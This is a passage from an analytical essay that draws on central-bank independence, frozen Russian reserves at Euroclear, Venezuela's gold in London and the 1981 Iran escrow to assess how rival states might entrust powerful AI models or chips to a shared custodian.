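**Voting rules.** Congress can still require Senate confirmation of a commission's members, a quorum, or a large majority for any decision. A president could fire everyone who disagreed, but the commission could then do nothing until the Senate approved replacements. Such paralysis would be a serious defect in most agencies but could be an advantage in a custodian, provided that the model stays locked whenever the commission cannot act. The president might order somebody else to unlock it, so the rule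 would need physical or cryptographic controls behind it.

The main lesson for a foreign rival is that Congress can no longer guarantee a new regulator's independence from the president. A treaty might require this independence, but the rival could not be sure that the Supreme Court would uphold it. Even the Fed's protection comes from an ordinary law, which Congress could repeal.

### The second attempt to remove Cook

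The ruling left Trump free to try again to fire Cook with proper notice, so the dispute continued. On October 9, he set up a "committee of inquiry", the name of a panel that President Taft once used and that Roberts had mentioned in his opinion. Its three members all owe their positions to Trump: Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he chose to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for labor secretary.

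Cook's lawyer called the committee "demonstrably biased" and said Cook would be at meetings in Europe on the day of the first planned hearing (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). On November 6, both sides asked the judge to pause her lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks*, 2026). On November 17, Cook refused to take part in the hearing. The White House had already warned that the committee might count her absence against her (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The hearing is set for December 14 (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026).

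A hearing would do little to protect Cook if the judges had already decided. Her better protection is the "substantial" threshold for cause, which no court has yet applied to her case. The facts also seem to favor her. Brookings cites a Reuters report that other mortgage documents described one of the two homes as a vacation home, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive the lender. It is less certain that a court would keep her in office during a second lawsuit, because this time she would have had notice.

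The case of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, supports Posen's point about defenders. In late 2025 the Justice Department began a criminal investigation into what Powell had told Congress about a building renovation. A judge threw out its subpoenas. The department dropped the case in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican senator would not advance Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, until it did. A single senator had this leverage because Trump needed the Senate to confirm Warsh. *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, a Good Authority newsletter by political scientists, counts investors and members of Congress such as Senator Thom Tillis among the Fed's defenders, alongside the judges.

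Cook was still in office in early December 2026, more than 15 months after Trump declared her fired. That is a small part of a 14-year term, but a legal fight of that length could protect a particular AI model until newer ones had overtaken it. This would help only if the custodian kept control of the model during the fight, as Cook kept her vote.

### A central bank that belongs to many states

The Fed has to resist one government, while the ECB has to resist 21. But each of those 21 also has reason to stop the others from capturing the ECB, which makes it a closer model for custody among rivals than the Fed. The ECB's members also run it together, unlike the older arrangement in which one country's central bank stores other countries' gold and reserves. Russia and Venezuela both lost access to reserves they had stored abroad in this way.

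The European Central Bank's Governing Council decides interest rates. It consists of the six members of the executive board and the heads of the 21 national central banks. Only 21 of the 27 members vote at a time. The board members always vote, the heads of the central banks of the five largest countries share four votes in rotation, and the other 16 share eleven. Even the head of Germany's central bank therefore regularly goes without a vote. Members are supposed to act for the euro area as a whole and not for their own countries, and the bank keeps individual votes secret so that governments cannot easily punish them. A rival might find this secrecy less reassuring, because it would also hide any members who follow orders from home.

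The EU's treaties set out the European Central Bank's independence, its goal and the ban on its financing governments. Changing these rules requires the agreement of all 27 EU countries, including those that do not use the euro. A new government in Paris or Rome cannot repeal them with a majority in its own parliament, whereas Congress could repeal the Fed's protections. Rules this hard to change could be dangerous for something that changes as fast as AI. But the EU's treaties leave some room to adapt, because they fix stable prices as the goal and let the bank decide what that means, currently 2 percent inflation. An AI treaty could similarly ban any member from using a model alone and let the custodian set the technical limits.

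#### Latvia's governor

In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe. It then barred him from working as governor, which also kept him off the ECB's council. He and the ECB both challenged the ban at the EU's Court of Justice. EU law allows a member state to remove a governor only for serious misconduct or because he no longer meets the requirements for the job.

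In February 2019 the court annulled the ban because Latvia had not given the judges enough evidence of serious misconduct, and he returned to work. The judges did not stop the criminal case, and a Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023.

The ruling was probably right, though it might look embarrassing in hindsight. If governments did not have to support their accusations, any of them could remove a council member. The EU court also went further than its American counterpart did in Cook's case by examining the evidence as well as the procedure. But it took a year to decide, and Latvia obeyed only because it values its place in the EU. The United States and China do not belong to any court whose orders they would obey in the same way.

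#### Germany's constitutional court

The ECB began buying large amounts of government bonds in 2015 to raise inflation, which was then too low. German critics said this was a way of financing governments. The EU's court approved the program in 2018. In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court declared that the EU court's ruling was so poorly reasoned that it did not bind Germany. The German court said that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed within three months that it had weighed the program's side effects.

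Although the German judges could not give orders to the ECB, they could give them to the Bundesbank, which made the purchases in Germany. The ECB insisted that it answered only to the EU's court, but it avoided a direct confrontation by letting the Bundesbank pass documents about the ECB's reasoning to the German government and parliament. Parliament said in July that it was satisfied, and the purchases continued.

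A shared AI custodian would face the same risk wherever it kept its machines. If the council sat in Geneva but the data center was in Texas, a Texas judge or the Commerce Department could give orders to the people who ran the data center. The ECB could have let other central banks buy the German bonds if necessary. A custodian would need a similar backup, with enough computing power to carry on without its machines in any one country.

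#### Greece in 2015

In January 2015, Greece elected a government that wanted easier terms from its creditors. On February 4, the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as security for its ordinary loans to banks. Greek banks came to depend on emergency loans from Greece's central bank, and the ECB's council could cap those loans by a two-thirds vote. The council raised the cap repeatedly as frightened customers withdrew their money. In late June, the government broke off talks and called a referendum on the creditors' terms. The council then froze the cap at about €89 billion. The banks closed the next day, and Greeks could withdraw only €60 a day from cash machines. Voters rejected the terms on July 5, but within about a week their government accepted a deal that was at least as harsh.

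Greek ministers said that the ECB had forced them to surrender. The ECB said that it was following its rules, which forbid lending to insolvent banks. Without a rescue deal, the Greek government might have defaulted, which would have bankrupted the banks. Both accounts have some merit. The ECB could not lend without limit to banks that might soon collapse, but whether they would collapse depended partly on what the ECB did. The ECB was also not a neutral party, because it was one of the three institutions that supervised Greece's rescue program.

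A shared custodian can therefore hurt a member badly without breaking any rule. If an AI custodian allocated computing time that a member's hospitals or army relied on, suspending that access "for safety" during a dispute would look like blackmail. The members could agree in advance on a minimum level of access that the custodian must maintain until a separate body has decided the dispute. They should also keep the custodian out of negotiations between members.

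### A goal that nobody can measure

Central banks have a great advantage over any AI custodian because people can see how well they are doing. A separate agency publishes the inflation figures every month, and anyone who buys groceries can roughly check them. Bond prices also show what investors expect inflation to be in ten years. A bank that has secretly given in to political pressure will eventually miss its inflation target and have to explain why.

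The measurement of inflation needs protection too. Argentina's government manipulated its inflation figures for years after 2007. In August 2025, the same month he tried to fire Cook, Trump dismissed the head of the agency that produces the US inflation figures after it published a weak jobs report.

Nobody has a figure of this kind for "the long-term benefit of humanity" or even for safety. A custodian that misused a model might still have excellent scores on every public test. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should hand power to independent officials only if they can state a goal clearly enough for progress to be monitored and the public broadly agrees on that goal. AI currently meets neither condition. The public might agree that AI should be safe, but rivals disagree about which armies should be allowed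 to use it and for what.

A central bank usually discovers a mistake within a year or two and can correct it. Fear of losing its reputation restrains it because it will face the same public again. But a custodian that helped one side gain a decisive advantage might never have to face the others again, and its good record until then would be little evidence that it could be trusted.

A central bank's bans carry over to AI custody better than its goals do. The ECB may not lend directly to governments, so no one has to judge whether a particular loan would be wise. Rivals could similarly forbid a custodian to train a new model without everyone's approval, to run the model outside listed data centers, or to give one member access that the others lack. Inspectors could check logs, chips and electricity use for breaches. Bans can still be disputed, as the German case showed, and they don't specify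 what a custodian should do in an emergency. The custodian would need discretion in emergencies, and its members would have no monthly figure, such as the inflation rate, by which to judge how it used that discretion.

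## Russian assets and Venezuelan gold held abroad

Central banks also keep savings, called reserves, in other countries. Reserves are mostly foreign bonds, foreign currency and gold, and a country draws on them to pay for imports or support its currency in a crisis. Russia has been unable to access about €185 billion of its reserves in Belgium since 2022, and Venezuela has been trying to withdraw gold from London since 2018. In both cases the trouble came from the surrounding states, not from the custodians, which were respectable and solvent.

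### Why states store reserves abroad

Gold kept at home is safe from foreigners but awkward to use. A central bank that keeps bars at the Bank of England can sell them or borrow against them in London, the main gold market, without moving them. Padinger reports in *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold* that the Bank's vault holds about 400,000 bars, including those of dozens of other countries. Bonds are even harder to take home, because a modern euro bond is an entry in an electronic register that somebody in Europe has to keep.

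Property and contract law give the owner its basic protection. Bars in the vault still belong to the customer, and the custodian has promised to follow the customer's instructions. Sovereign immunity also stops one state's courts from letting creditors take another state's property, and many countries give central banks extra protection. But immunity was designed to restrain courts and creditors, and lawyers disagree about whether it also stops a government from freezing assets by decree.

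The custodian also has to be honest to keep its customers. Euroclear, the Brussels company that holds the Russian assets, looks after more than €38 trillion in securities, according to *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026). The Russian central bank's €185 billion is about half a percent of that, and cheating one customer for such a small share could drive away the others. However, the governments that regulate Euroclear have different incentives, and they made the decisions that mattered. A custodian set up to guard a single AI system would have no other customers to lose, so it would lack even this incentive to be honest.

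### How Russia's bonds turned into cash

Euroclear is a securities depository. Its former chief executive described it to Balliauw as "the notary or the accountant of the financial markets". When one investor sells a bond to another, Euroclear makes sure the seller gets the money and the buyer gets the bond, and it records who owns what.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned transactions involving the Russian central bank's reserves. Estimates of the total frozen range from €260 billion to €290 billion, most of it at Euroclear. The companies and governments that had issued the bonds in those reserves kept paying interest and repaid the bonds when they fell due, but Euroclear could not pass the money on, so it accumulated as cash.

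The change matters legally because a customer owns the bonds that a depository holds for it, whereas cash at Euroclear's bank is a debt that Euroclear owes the customer. Euroclear can invest that money in the meantime. Russia therefore went from owning bonds to being owed money by a Belgian company, without either side having agreed to the change. Russian funds now make up more than 80 percent of Euroclear's own balance sheet, its chief executive Valérie Urbain said in an interview reported in Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026).

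### Freezing, taking the income and confiscating

People often call all of this "seizing Russian assets", but European governments have considered several different measures:

| Measure | Who gets the use of the money | What Russia is still owed | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Nobody outside Euroclear | The full sum | In force since 2022 |
| Taking the income | Ukraine | The full sum, without the interest it earned | Agreed in 2024 |
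| Reparations loan | Ukraine | The full sum, on paper | Proposed in 2025 and dropped |
| Confiscation | Whoever takes it | Nothing | Never adopted |

The legal defense of the freeze is that a state may break some of its obligations to an aggressor to make it stop. The Belgian law professors Colaert and Dermine explain in *A Cost-Free Reparation Loan that Costs Billions and Reconstructs Nothing* that such countermeasures must be proportionate, temporary and reversible. A freeze, unlike confiscation, passes this test because a government can lift it and hand everything back.

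The income was easier to take. Euroclear earned about €5 billion a year by investing the cash. Belgium began giving Ukraine the corporate tax on this income in 2023, and a deal in May 2024 sent Ukraine the rest, except for 0.3 percent to cover Euroclear's costs and 10 percent that Euroclear could hold temporarily against Russian lawsuits. The EU argued that Euroclear's customers had no contractual right to interest on cash, so the profit had never belonged to Russia. This is a reasonable reading of the contract, but it is less reassuring to a customer, who would normally have withdrawn the cash or bought another bond with it.

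The longer a freeze lasts, the more it resembles confiscation. At €5 billion a year on €185 billion, a return of about 2.7 percent, Russia would miss out on €50 billion over ten years, more than a quarter of the original sum, without any confiscation. The income has begun to shrink, to €3.6 billion so far in 2026, 6 percent less than a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026). In 2024 the G7 countries arranged about $50 billion in loans to Ukraine that future income from the assets is supposed to repay, so the lenders now have their own reason to want the freeze to last.

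### The loan that Europe decided against

When American aid to Ukraine largely stopped in 2025, European governments began to consider using the €185 billion itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a "reparations loan", in which Euroclear would lend €140 billion of the cash to the EU without interest and the EU would lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear, so the Commission could say that the plan was not confiscation.

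If the sanctions ended, Russia could demand its money at once, but Euroclear would have lent out three quarters of it. Colaert and Dermine thought it unlikely that Ukraine would ever repay, because states rarely pay war reparations. The sanctions also needed unanimous renewal every six months, so a single government, such as Hungary's, could have ended them and allowed Russia to demand its money.

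The EU's freeze on Russian assets used to expire twice a year unless all 27 governments renewed it. On December 12, 2025, the EU immobilized the assets indefinitely under an emergency power that does not need unanimity, though there is some dispute about whether the power covers this. The regulation also bars the recognition or enforcement of any ruling that Russia obtains against the measures, according to *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets*, an analysis by the research institute IISD.

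Belgium still refused to agree to the loan. Its prime minister, Bart De Wever, feared that Russia would win a claim for damages which Belgium, as Euroclear's home, would have to pay. The frozen sum is about 30 percent of Belgium's yearly output. A 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union, which Russia inherited, lets Russia take an expropriation claim to an independent arbitration panel. De Wever wanted all the other members to give unlimited guarantees and end their own investment treaties with Russia. He also said that if Europe used the assets in Belgium, it should use the roughly €80 billion held by other countries too.

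At a summit on December 18, the Commission suddenly accepted most of what Belgium had asked for. By about 10 p.m., Balliauw recounts, the only word still in dispute was "uncapped", in the promise of a "full and uncapped" guarantee for Belgium. Italy's prime minister said her parliament would never approve it. France, whose banks held about €18 billion in Russian assets, sided with her, and other leaders worried about what Moscow would do to their companies in Russia. Within hours, the leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion together instead, but Hungary held up that loan until April 2026.

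European leaders were willing to use Russia's money while Belgium carried most of the risk, but they changed their minds when they saw how much they might have to pay. Legal principle played some part, but the prospect of an enormous claim before a tribunal that no European government controlled probably mattered more. Rivals could use this in an agreement on AI by letting a tribunal outside the host state's control hold it liable for a breach. The host would probably try to escape that liability later. The EU has already blocked enforcement of Russian rulings on its territory, and the Commission's draft law for the loan called on members to end their investment treaties with Russia.

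On May 15, 2026, a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.17 trillion rubles in damages, according to Meduza's *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages, keeps Russian assets frozen*. Euroclear appealed, said the court had no jurisdiction, and in June sued the central bank in Belgium to block the award, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Each side has now gone to a court in its own country, but neither court can force the other side to comply. The award might still hurt Euroclear if a third country enforced it.

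The argument about the loan has not ended. In August 2026 Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Spain asked the Commission to look for new ways to use the assets, and Belgium's defense minister ruled this out, according to Euractiv's *Belgien lehnt den Einsatz russischer Vermögenswerte für die Ukraine entschieden ab*. In October Ukraine asked for another €70 billion. De Wever told his parliament he was certain the Commission would not reopen the question, but complained that newer leaders were reviving arguments he thought he had already defeated, The Brussels Times reported in *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). Custody that depends on one prime minister's refusal will look weaker after the next Belgian election.

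### Whose gold is it?

Nobody disputes that the gold in London belongs to the Central Bank of Venezuela. The dispute is about who speaks for that bank.

Venezuela deposited the gold in 2008. In 2018 the Bank of England declined a request to withdraw some of it, citing rules against money laundering. President Nicolás Maduro had just claimed victory in an election that Britain considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 the opposition-led National Assembly named its head, Juan Guaidó, interim president of Venezuela, and on February 4 the British foreign secretary recognized him.

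Since 1980 Britain's policy had been to recognize states, not governments, and a minister called the decision a "case specific exception". It changed little in practice. Maduro kept at least some control of Venezuela, and Britain kept its ambassador in Caracas and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London. But in July 2019 Guaidó appointed a second board for the central bank, and the Bank of England began to receive conflicting instructions about the same gold. Maduro's board sued in May 2020, and the Bank asked the court to decide whose instructions it should follow.

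The UK Supreme Court applied the "one voice" principle in *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021). Under this principle, recognizing foreign leaders is the government's job, and British courts must treat its statement as conclusive. The Court of Appeal had thought that Britain might still implicitly accept Maduro as the person actually in charge. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that Britain did not recognize him as president "for any purpose". British courts therefore would not question Guaidó's appointments to the board, though the Supreme Court left one point open.

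Venezuela's highest court had declared Guaidó's appointments void under Venezuelan law, and the British judges would normally have to consider whether to respect its rulings. They sent this question back to a lower court, but warned that British courts could not give effect to any ruling based on the view that Guaidó was not president. In 2023 the English courts confirmed that they would not recognize foreign judgments that conflict with the British government's stated view, according to *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised?* (2023), an analysis by barristers at Deka Chambers.

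The principle is defensible, because judges know less than diplomats about who runs a foreign country, and it would be chaotic if a country's courts and ministers dealt with different presidents. Many people would also say that Britain was right about the election. But the effect on custody was drastic. With a short statement, the British government changed who the Bank's client was, without confiscating the gold or ordering the Bank to break its contract.

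Guaidó's side never got the gold out either. In December 2022, his allies in the assembly voted to end the interim presidency. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. On January 5, the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Britain still did not recognize Venezuela's government (Hansard, 2026). When asked about the gold, she said the Bank of England had to make its own decisions.

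Rodríguez tried again to recover the gold after two earthquakes on June 24 killed thousands of people, and wrote to King Charles. In August her government and representatives of the opposition's assembly agreed to recover it together and spend it on reconstruction. By then the 31 tonnes were worth about $4 billion, roughly twice their value in the court case. Ramón López, one of the opposition's negotiators, said that the money would pass through accounts at the US Treasury and that international firms would audit the spending, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). He is the only source for this plan, but it would resemble the existing arrangement for Venezuela's oil revenue, which the Treasury pays out at Washington's discretion. Control would then pass from one host state, Britain, to another, the United States.

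On December 7, during a British minister's visit to Caracas, the two Venezuelan sides announced that they both accepted the central bank's board there as the only one entitled to the gold. They had also notified the court in London, Bastidas (2026) reports in *Venezuela y Reino Unido respaldan al BCV por oro en Londres*, an article for Venezuelan state radio. The Bank of England maintained that it needed a new court order before releasing the gold. Asked about the case, the British embassy pointed to earlier statements that the government was not part of it, according to La Verdad's *Gobierno interino aborda con el Reino Unido trámites para el desbloqueo* (2026). The ministers therefore defer to the Bank, the Bank to the courts, and the courts to the ministers on who is president, so an owner could spend years trying to find out who can approve a release.

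### Did other countries move their reserves?

These cases seem to have weakened trust in foreign custody without destroying it, since some other owners took their assets home but many did not. In a 2023 survey of 57 central banks by the investment company Invesco, 68 percent kept gold at home, up from 50 percent in 2020, and almost 60 percent of respondents said that the freezing of Russia's reserves had made gold more attractive. A 2025 survey of central banks by the World Gold Council, an industry body, found that 59 percent stored at least some gold at home, up from 41 percent a year earlier, though the Bank of England was still the most popular vault. The two surveys are hard to reconcile, so the results must depend a lot on which banks answer.

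India's figures are better evidence because they are in tonnes. In March 2022 its central bank held 296 of its 760 tonnes of gold at home, or 39 percent. By September 2025 it held 576 of 880 tonnes there, or 65 percent. The bank's governor said in 2024 that it had room to store the gold in India and that nobody should read anything more into the move, though a central banker would probably say that whatever the reason.

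Central banks also bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, over twice the average of the previous decade. Sanctions are one possible reason, along with high inflation, the sharp fall in bond prices in 2022 and widespread worry about American debt. But *Gold as International Reserves* (2023), by the economists Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell, found that central banks held a larger share of their reserves in gold when the economies that issue the main reserve currencies imposed financial sanctions. That pattern is hard to explain by inflation alone.

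Currencies' shares of world reserves changed much less. The dollar's share slipped from 59 percent at the end of 2021 to 58 percent at the end of 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund, continuing a decline from about 71 percent around 2000. It fell further in the first half of 2025, but the Fund attributed nearly all of that to a weaker dollar. The euro's share stayed near 20 percent, even though Europe held most of the frozen money. Urbain said in an interview reported by Kommersant that foreign investors had begun to doubt the rule of law in the EU, but she had a strong interest in discouraging confiscation, and the reserve figures show little sign of such doubts.

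Owners may have been worried but had few safer places to move their reserves. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Switzerland all joined the sanctions, so a central bank that swapped euros for yen would have gained no safety. China's currency was a political alternative, but China restricts the movement of money across its borders. Much of the shift was into gold stored at home, the one asset that no foreign government could freeze. States that depend on foreign AI may similarly have many reasons to leave their providers but few alternatives.

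### Did custody fail?

On the harsher reading, custody failed completely. Governments keep reserves for emergencies, and Russia and Venezuela lost access to theirs in an emergency, despite honest custodians and contracts. A government that cannot pay for imports is little better off if a foreign state has blocked its money rather than confiscated it.

On a more charitable reading, the custodians have protected the property. Europe was funding Ukraine's side of a large war while €185 billion of Russian assets sat in Brussels, and it chose to borrow rather than seize them. Few wartime governments of the last century were so careful with an enemy's property. Russia still has a claim to the full sum, which it could collect after a peace agreement or, as De Wever expects, trade away as reparations. The Venezuelan gold is still in the vault and has doubled in value.

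Both readings are right about money, because the owners lost the use of it but kept their title. For AI, the harsher reading is closer to the truth. Gold is still valuable after eight years in court, but a leading model may be out of date within months, so the owner would lose almost all of its value even if the freeze were reversible on paper. Going from freezing an asset to taking its income would also be more dangerous with AI. Euroclear earned interest on Russia's cash without using any of it up or harming Russia directly. A host state that ran a frozen model for its own benefit would be using the very system its rival had feared, even if it promised to return the weights afterwards.

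### Rival claimants to an AI system

Suppose a country stores its most powerful model in a data center abroad, and the custodian agrees to follow the instructions of that country's government. After a disputed election or a coup, two ministers send opposite instructions. Under the British precedent, the host state's executive decides which minister represents the government. It may decide honestly, but a host that wanted the model could get it by recognizing a friendly claimant who would then consent to its use. The custodian would have followed its instructions, and the courts might be unable to object.

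Diplomatic protection would only partly help. Estonia keeps backups of government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that treats the premises much like an embassy, so the local police may not enter without permission. This protects the machines from searches and creditors. It does not settle who may give permission if two people claim to govern Estonia, and the machines still depend on Luxembourg for electricity.

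The parties could settle the question in advance by defining the client in terms the host cannot reinterpret. They could name the officials who may give instructions, with a rule for replacing them, or let an outside tribunal choose between claimants. But a new regime can arrest named officials, and those who have fled may keep giving orders long after they have lost all support at home. A tribunal would be fairer but slow, so the agreement also needs a rule for the period of the dispute, when a neutral third party might hold the keys. The safest default is probably the same minimum access that members of a shared custodian would need, with no new uses, extra computing power or copies of the weights for anyone.

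Unlike Venezuela with its gold, a country that stores an AI model abroad can keep a second copy at home. If it has enough chips of its own to run that copy, a freeze abroad does it little harm. But keeping a copy defeats the purpose if the country moved the model abroad to assure rivals that no government had a private one. If the country gives up its home copy, it has to trust the host state not to freeze the only one left.

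## Escrow between enemies, from the 1981 Iran settlement to pledged AI chips

In January 1981 the Bank of England held about $8 billion of Iranian assets for a few hours and then paid them out as agreed, in a deal between two governments that would not sign the same document. But the bank has been unable to hand over Venezuela's gold for eight years.

### The exchange of January 1981

Iranian militants stormed the American embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets under American control, about $12 billion according to Fortune (2016). By late 1980 both governments were ready to trade the remaining 52 hostages for the money, but neither wanted to go first. Iran told the Americans that neither Carter's signature nor that of Ronald Reagan, who would replace him on January 20, was a guarantee.

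Algeria, the intermediary, got around this by issuing the terms as its own declaration, which each government accepted separately. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) lays out these steps:

1. The United States moves the assets to a central bank that both sides accept, into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank. The parties chose the Bank of England.
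2. Algeria's government certifies to its central bank that the 52 Americans have safely left Iran.
3. Algeria's central bank tells the Bank of England to pay out.

Until the certificate arrived, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. The assets went back to the United States if Iran withdrew, or if the United States gave notice and the hostages were still in Iran when it expired. But if the hostages left during those 72 hours, Iran still got paid, so the United States could not avoid payment by cancelling just before their plane took off.

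Carter started moving the assets on January 16. Officials transferred the gold, about 1.6 million ounces, without shipping it. They relabeled some 4,000 bars in Manhattan as the Bank of England's, while the Bank relabeled the same amount of its own gold in London as American, Time reported. A larger sum, about $4.8 billion, was in the European branches of American banks, which had already taken about $1.8 billion of it to cover Iran's unpaid loans, according to Time's *Hostage Breakthrough*. In *United States-Iran Agreement on Release of the American Hostages*, Carter (1981) told Congress that he had ordered the banks to return this money and had canceled any rights to the assets that creditors had won in court.

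The Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981), a chronology drawn from press reports, covers the last two days almost hour by hour. The American negotiator signed in Algiers at about 4 a.m. Washington time on January 19. Carter announced that Iran would get the assets after the hostages were free, while Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, said the hostages would go free after the assets had been deposited. Both statements were correct because the settlement separated depositing the assets from paying them to Iran.

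Then the Bank of England found that a document from Iran's central bank was missing. Nabavi also objected to an 11-page appendix, which he thought American banks had slipped in to make Iran give up any claim beyond the $8 billion. Algerian diplomats reportedly persuaded him that it was neither new nor harmful. At 7 a.m. on January 20, Algeria announced that all the money was in the account. Reagan was sworn in at noon, and the hostages' plane took off at about 12:25 p.m.

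The Bank of England then divided the money:

| Destination | Amount |
|---|---|
| The New York Fed, to pay off loans to Iran from groups of banks that included American ones | $3.667 billion |
| Kept in escrow for other bank debts, until the parties agreed on the sums | $1.418 billion |
| Iran | A little under $3 billion |

### Why neither side cheated

Once the money was in London, Iran could get it only by releasing the hostages, and the United States could not take it back after they were released, so neither side would have gained by cheating. The intermediaries also had little room to cheat, because the Bank of England held the money but could pay it out only on Algeria's order.

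The trigger was the departure of 52 people from Iran, which was easy to observe. Algerian doctors examined them and Algerian planes flew them out. Nobody had to judge Iran's intentions or whether it was complying with the spirit of the agreement.

The exchange was also fast. Less than five and a half hours passed between Algeria's announcement and the takeoff, and the United States changed presidents in between. The next day Reagan's aides said they were reviewing the agreements, and there was a rumor in Washington that he might repudiate them because of how Iran had treated the hostages. A spokesman said the United States was bound by international law. By then Reagan could no longer take back most of what Iran had wanted immediately.

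Escrow was only part of the reason the two sides settled. Iran was fighting a war with Iraq and needed money. Nabavi said Iran would put the hostages on trial as spies rather than negotiate with Reagan, who had called the Iranians "barbarians". Carter wanted to finish before he left office. Escrow removed each side's fear of handing over what it held and getting nothing in return, but there would have been no deal if either side had preferred to keep what it held.

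The neutral account in London made a large difference to Iran, which waited a few hours for the money there but six years for a surplus held by its opponent. The New York Fed had received more than it needed to pay off the loans, partly because Iran had already repaid some of the non-American lenders directly. With interest, the surplus had grown to $485 million by March 1986. The United States did not claim to own this money, but argued that only negotiations could settle what should happen to it. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986) held that the United States could not keep Iranian funds that were not needed under the agreement, and the United States returned most of the surplus in 1987.

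### The account that Iran had to refill

About $2.2 billion more was in banks inside the United States, where about 380 American companies were suing Iran for some $3 billion. The declaration moved these disputes to a new arbitration body in The Hague, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. As the money left the American banks, half went to Iran and half into a security account, until that account held $1 billion. The account paid the tribunal's awards against Iran. Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, and would get back whatever was left after the last award.

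The parties put this account in the Netherlands, again in the name of Algeria's central bank. Before the money arrived, the Dutch and American governments agreed on special protections for the account, printed in Tractatenblad's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981). Creditors could not seize the funds in either country, and the bank could not invest them in the United States or Iran. Russia's bonds in Brussels and Venezuela's gold in London had no special agreement like this.

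The account served its main purpose, since an American company that won its case could collect without Iran's cooperation. By 2016, the tribunal had closed thousands of private cases, and only disputes between the two governments were left (McAsey, 2016, *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*).

Iran's obligation to top up the account worked less well. In September 1993 the United States brought *United States v. Iran, Case A28*, complaining that Iran had let the balance fall too low. A partial settlement, recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), moved what remained of the $1.418 billion for bank debts into the security account. In December 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach since late 1992, but it could not fill the account itself. By then Iran had long since received its money from London and had little to gain by paying in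 more.

### Chips as a pledge

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure countries that fear its AI by placing valuable resources in escrow with a third party. It would lose them if it broke a promise not to use AI to threaten other states' survival. This resembles the security account more than the hostage exchange, because the pledge guarantees the owner's future conduct. They call the pledge a reducible cost, meaning one that a government incurs now and can recover later. The usual example is a bomb shelter, which signals a willingness to fight because the government recovers some of the expense only if war comes, whereas the owner of a pledge recovers it by keeping the peace.

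Deciding when the United States should get its pledge back is hard. If the holder must return it on a set date or at some stage of AI development, an aggressive government can behave well until it gets the pledge back and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer a pledge that the owner can keep using, so that it never has to be returned. The United States could house many AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its promise, that jurisdiction could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the holder could return the pledge long after the United States reached a given level of AI, which would give rivals a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

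Remote use means a country gives up much less in a permanent pledge, but it also exposes whatever runs on the chips. The weights would have to be in memory in a building that the United States does not control. The draft security standard discussed earlier would rule this out for the most valuable weights, because it would keep them on networks with no outside connections. The Americans would probably use the foreign chips for less sensitive work and keep their best models at home, so losing the chips would hurt less.

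Chips also lose value quickly. If they lost 30 percent a year (an invented figure), a $100 billion pledge would be worth about $24 billion after four years. The United States would have to keep sending new chips, as Iran had to keep refilling its account, and would have the same reasons to stop.

The parties also have to agree on the amount. A pledge large enough to deter an aggressive government may be too large for any legislature to approve. The pledge would also shrink relative to a growing economy, which is the power shift problem again. A pledge of $300 billion is 1 percent of a $30 trillion economy, but if AI made that economy ten times larger, it would be 0.1 percent. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the pledge as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. A government on the verge of dominating the world seems unlikely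 to hold back to save a few founding documents. Adding to the pledge is more promising, but it requires the largest payments just when the state has the least need to reassure anyone.

Chips have one advantage over money and artifacts, which is that they are part of what makes an AI power dangerous. A state that loses half its chips loses some of its ability to carry out the attack as well as some of its wealth. This helps only if the attack still depends on the chips. If the AI has already designed a new weapon, the factory that would build it matters more than the data center.

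Finally, a state strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might also be strong enough to take its pledged chips back by force. As a partial answer, Patell and Guest suggest that the custodian could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone. The attacker would then have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

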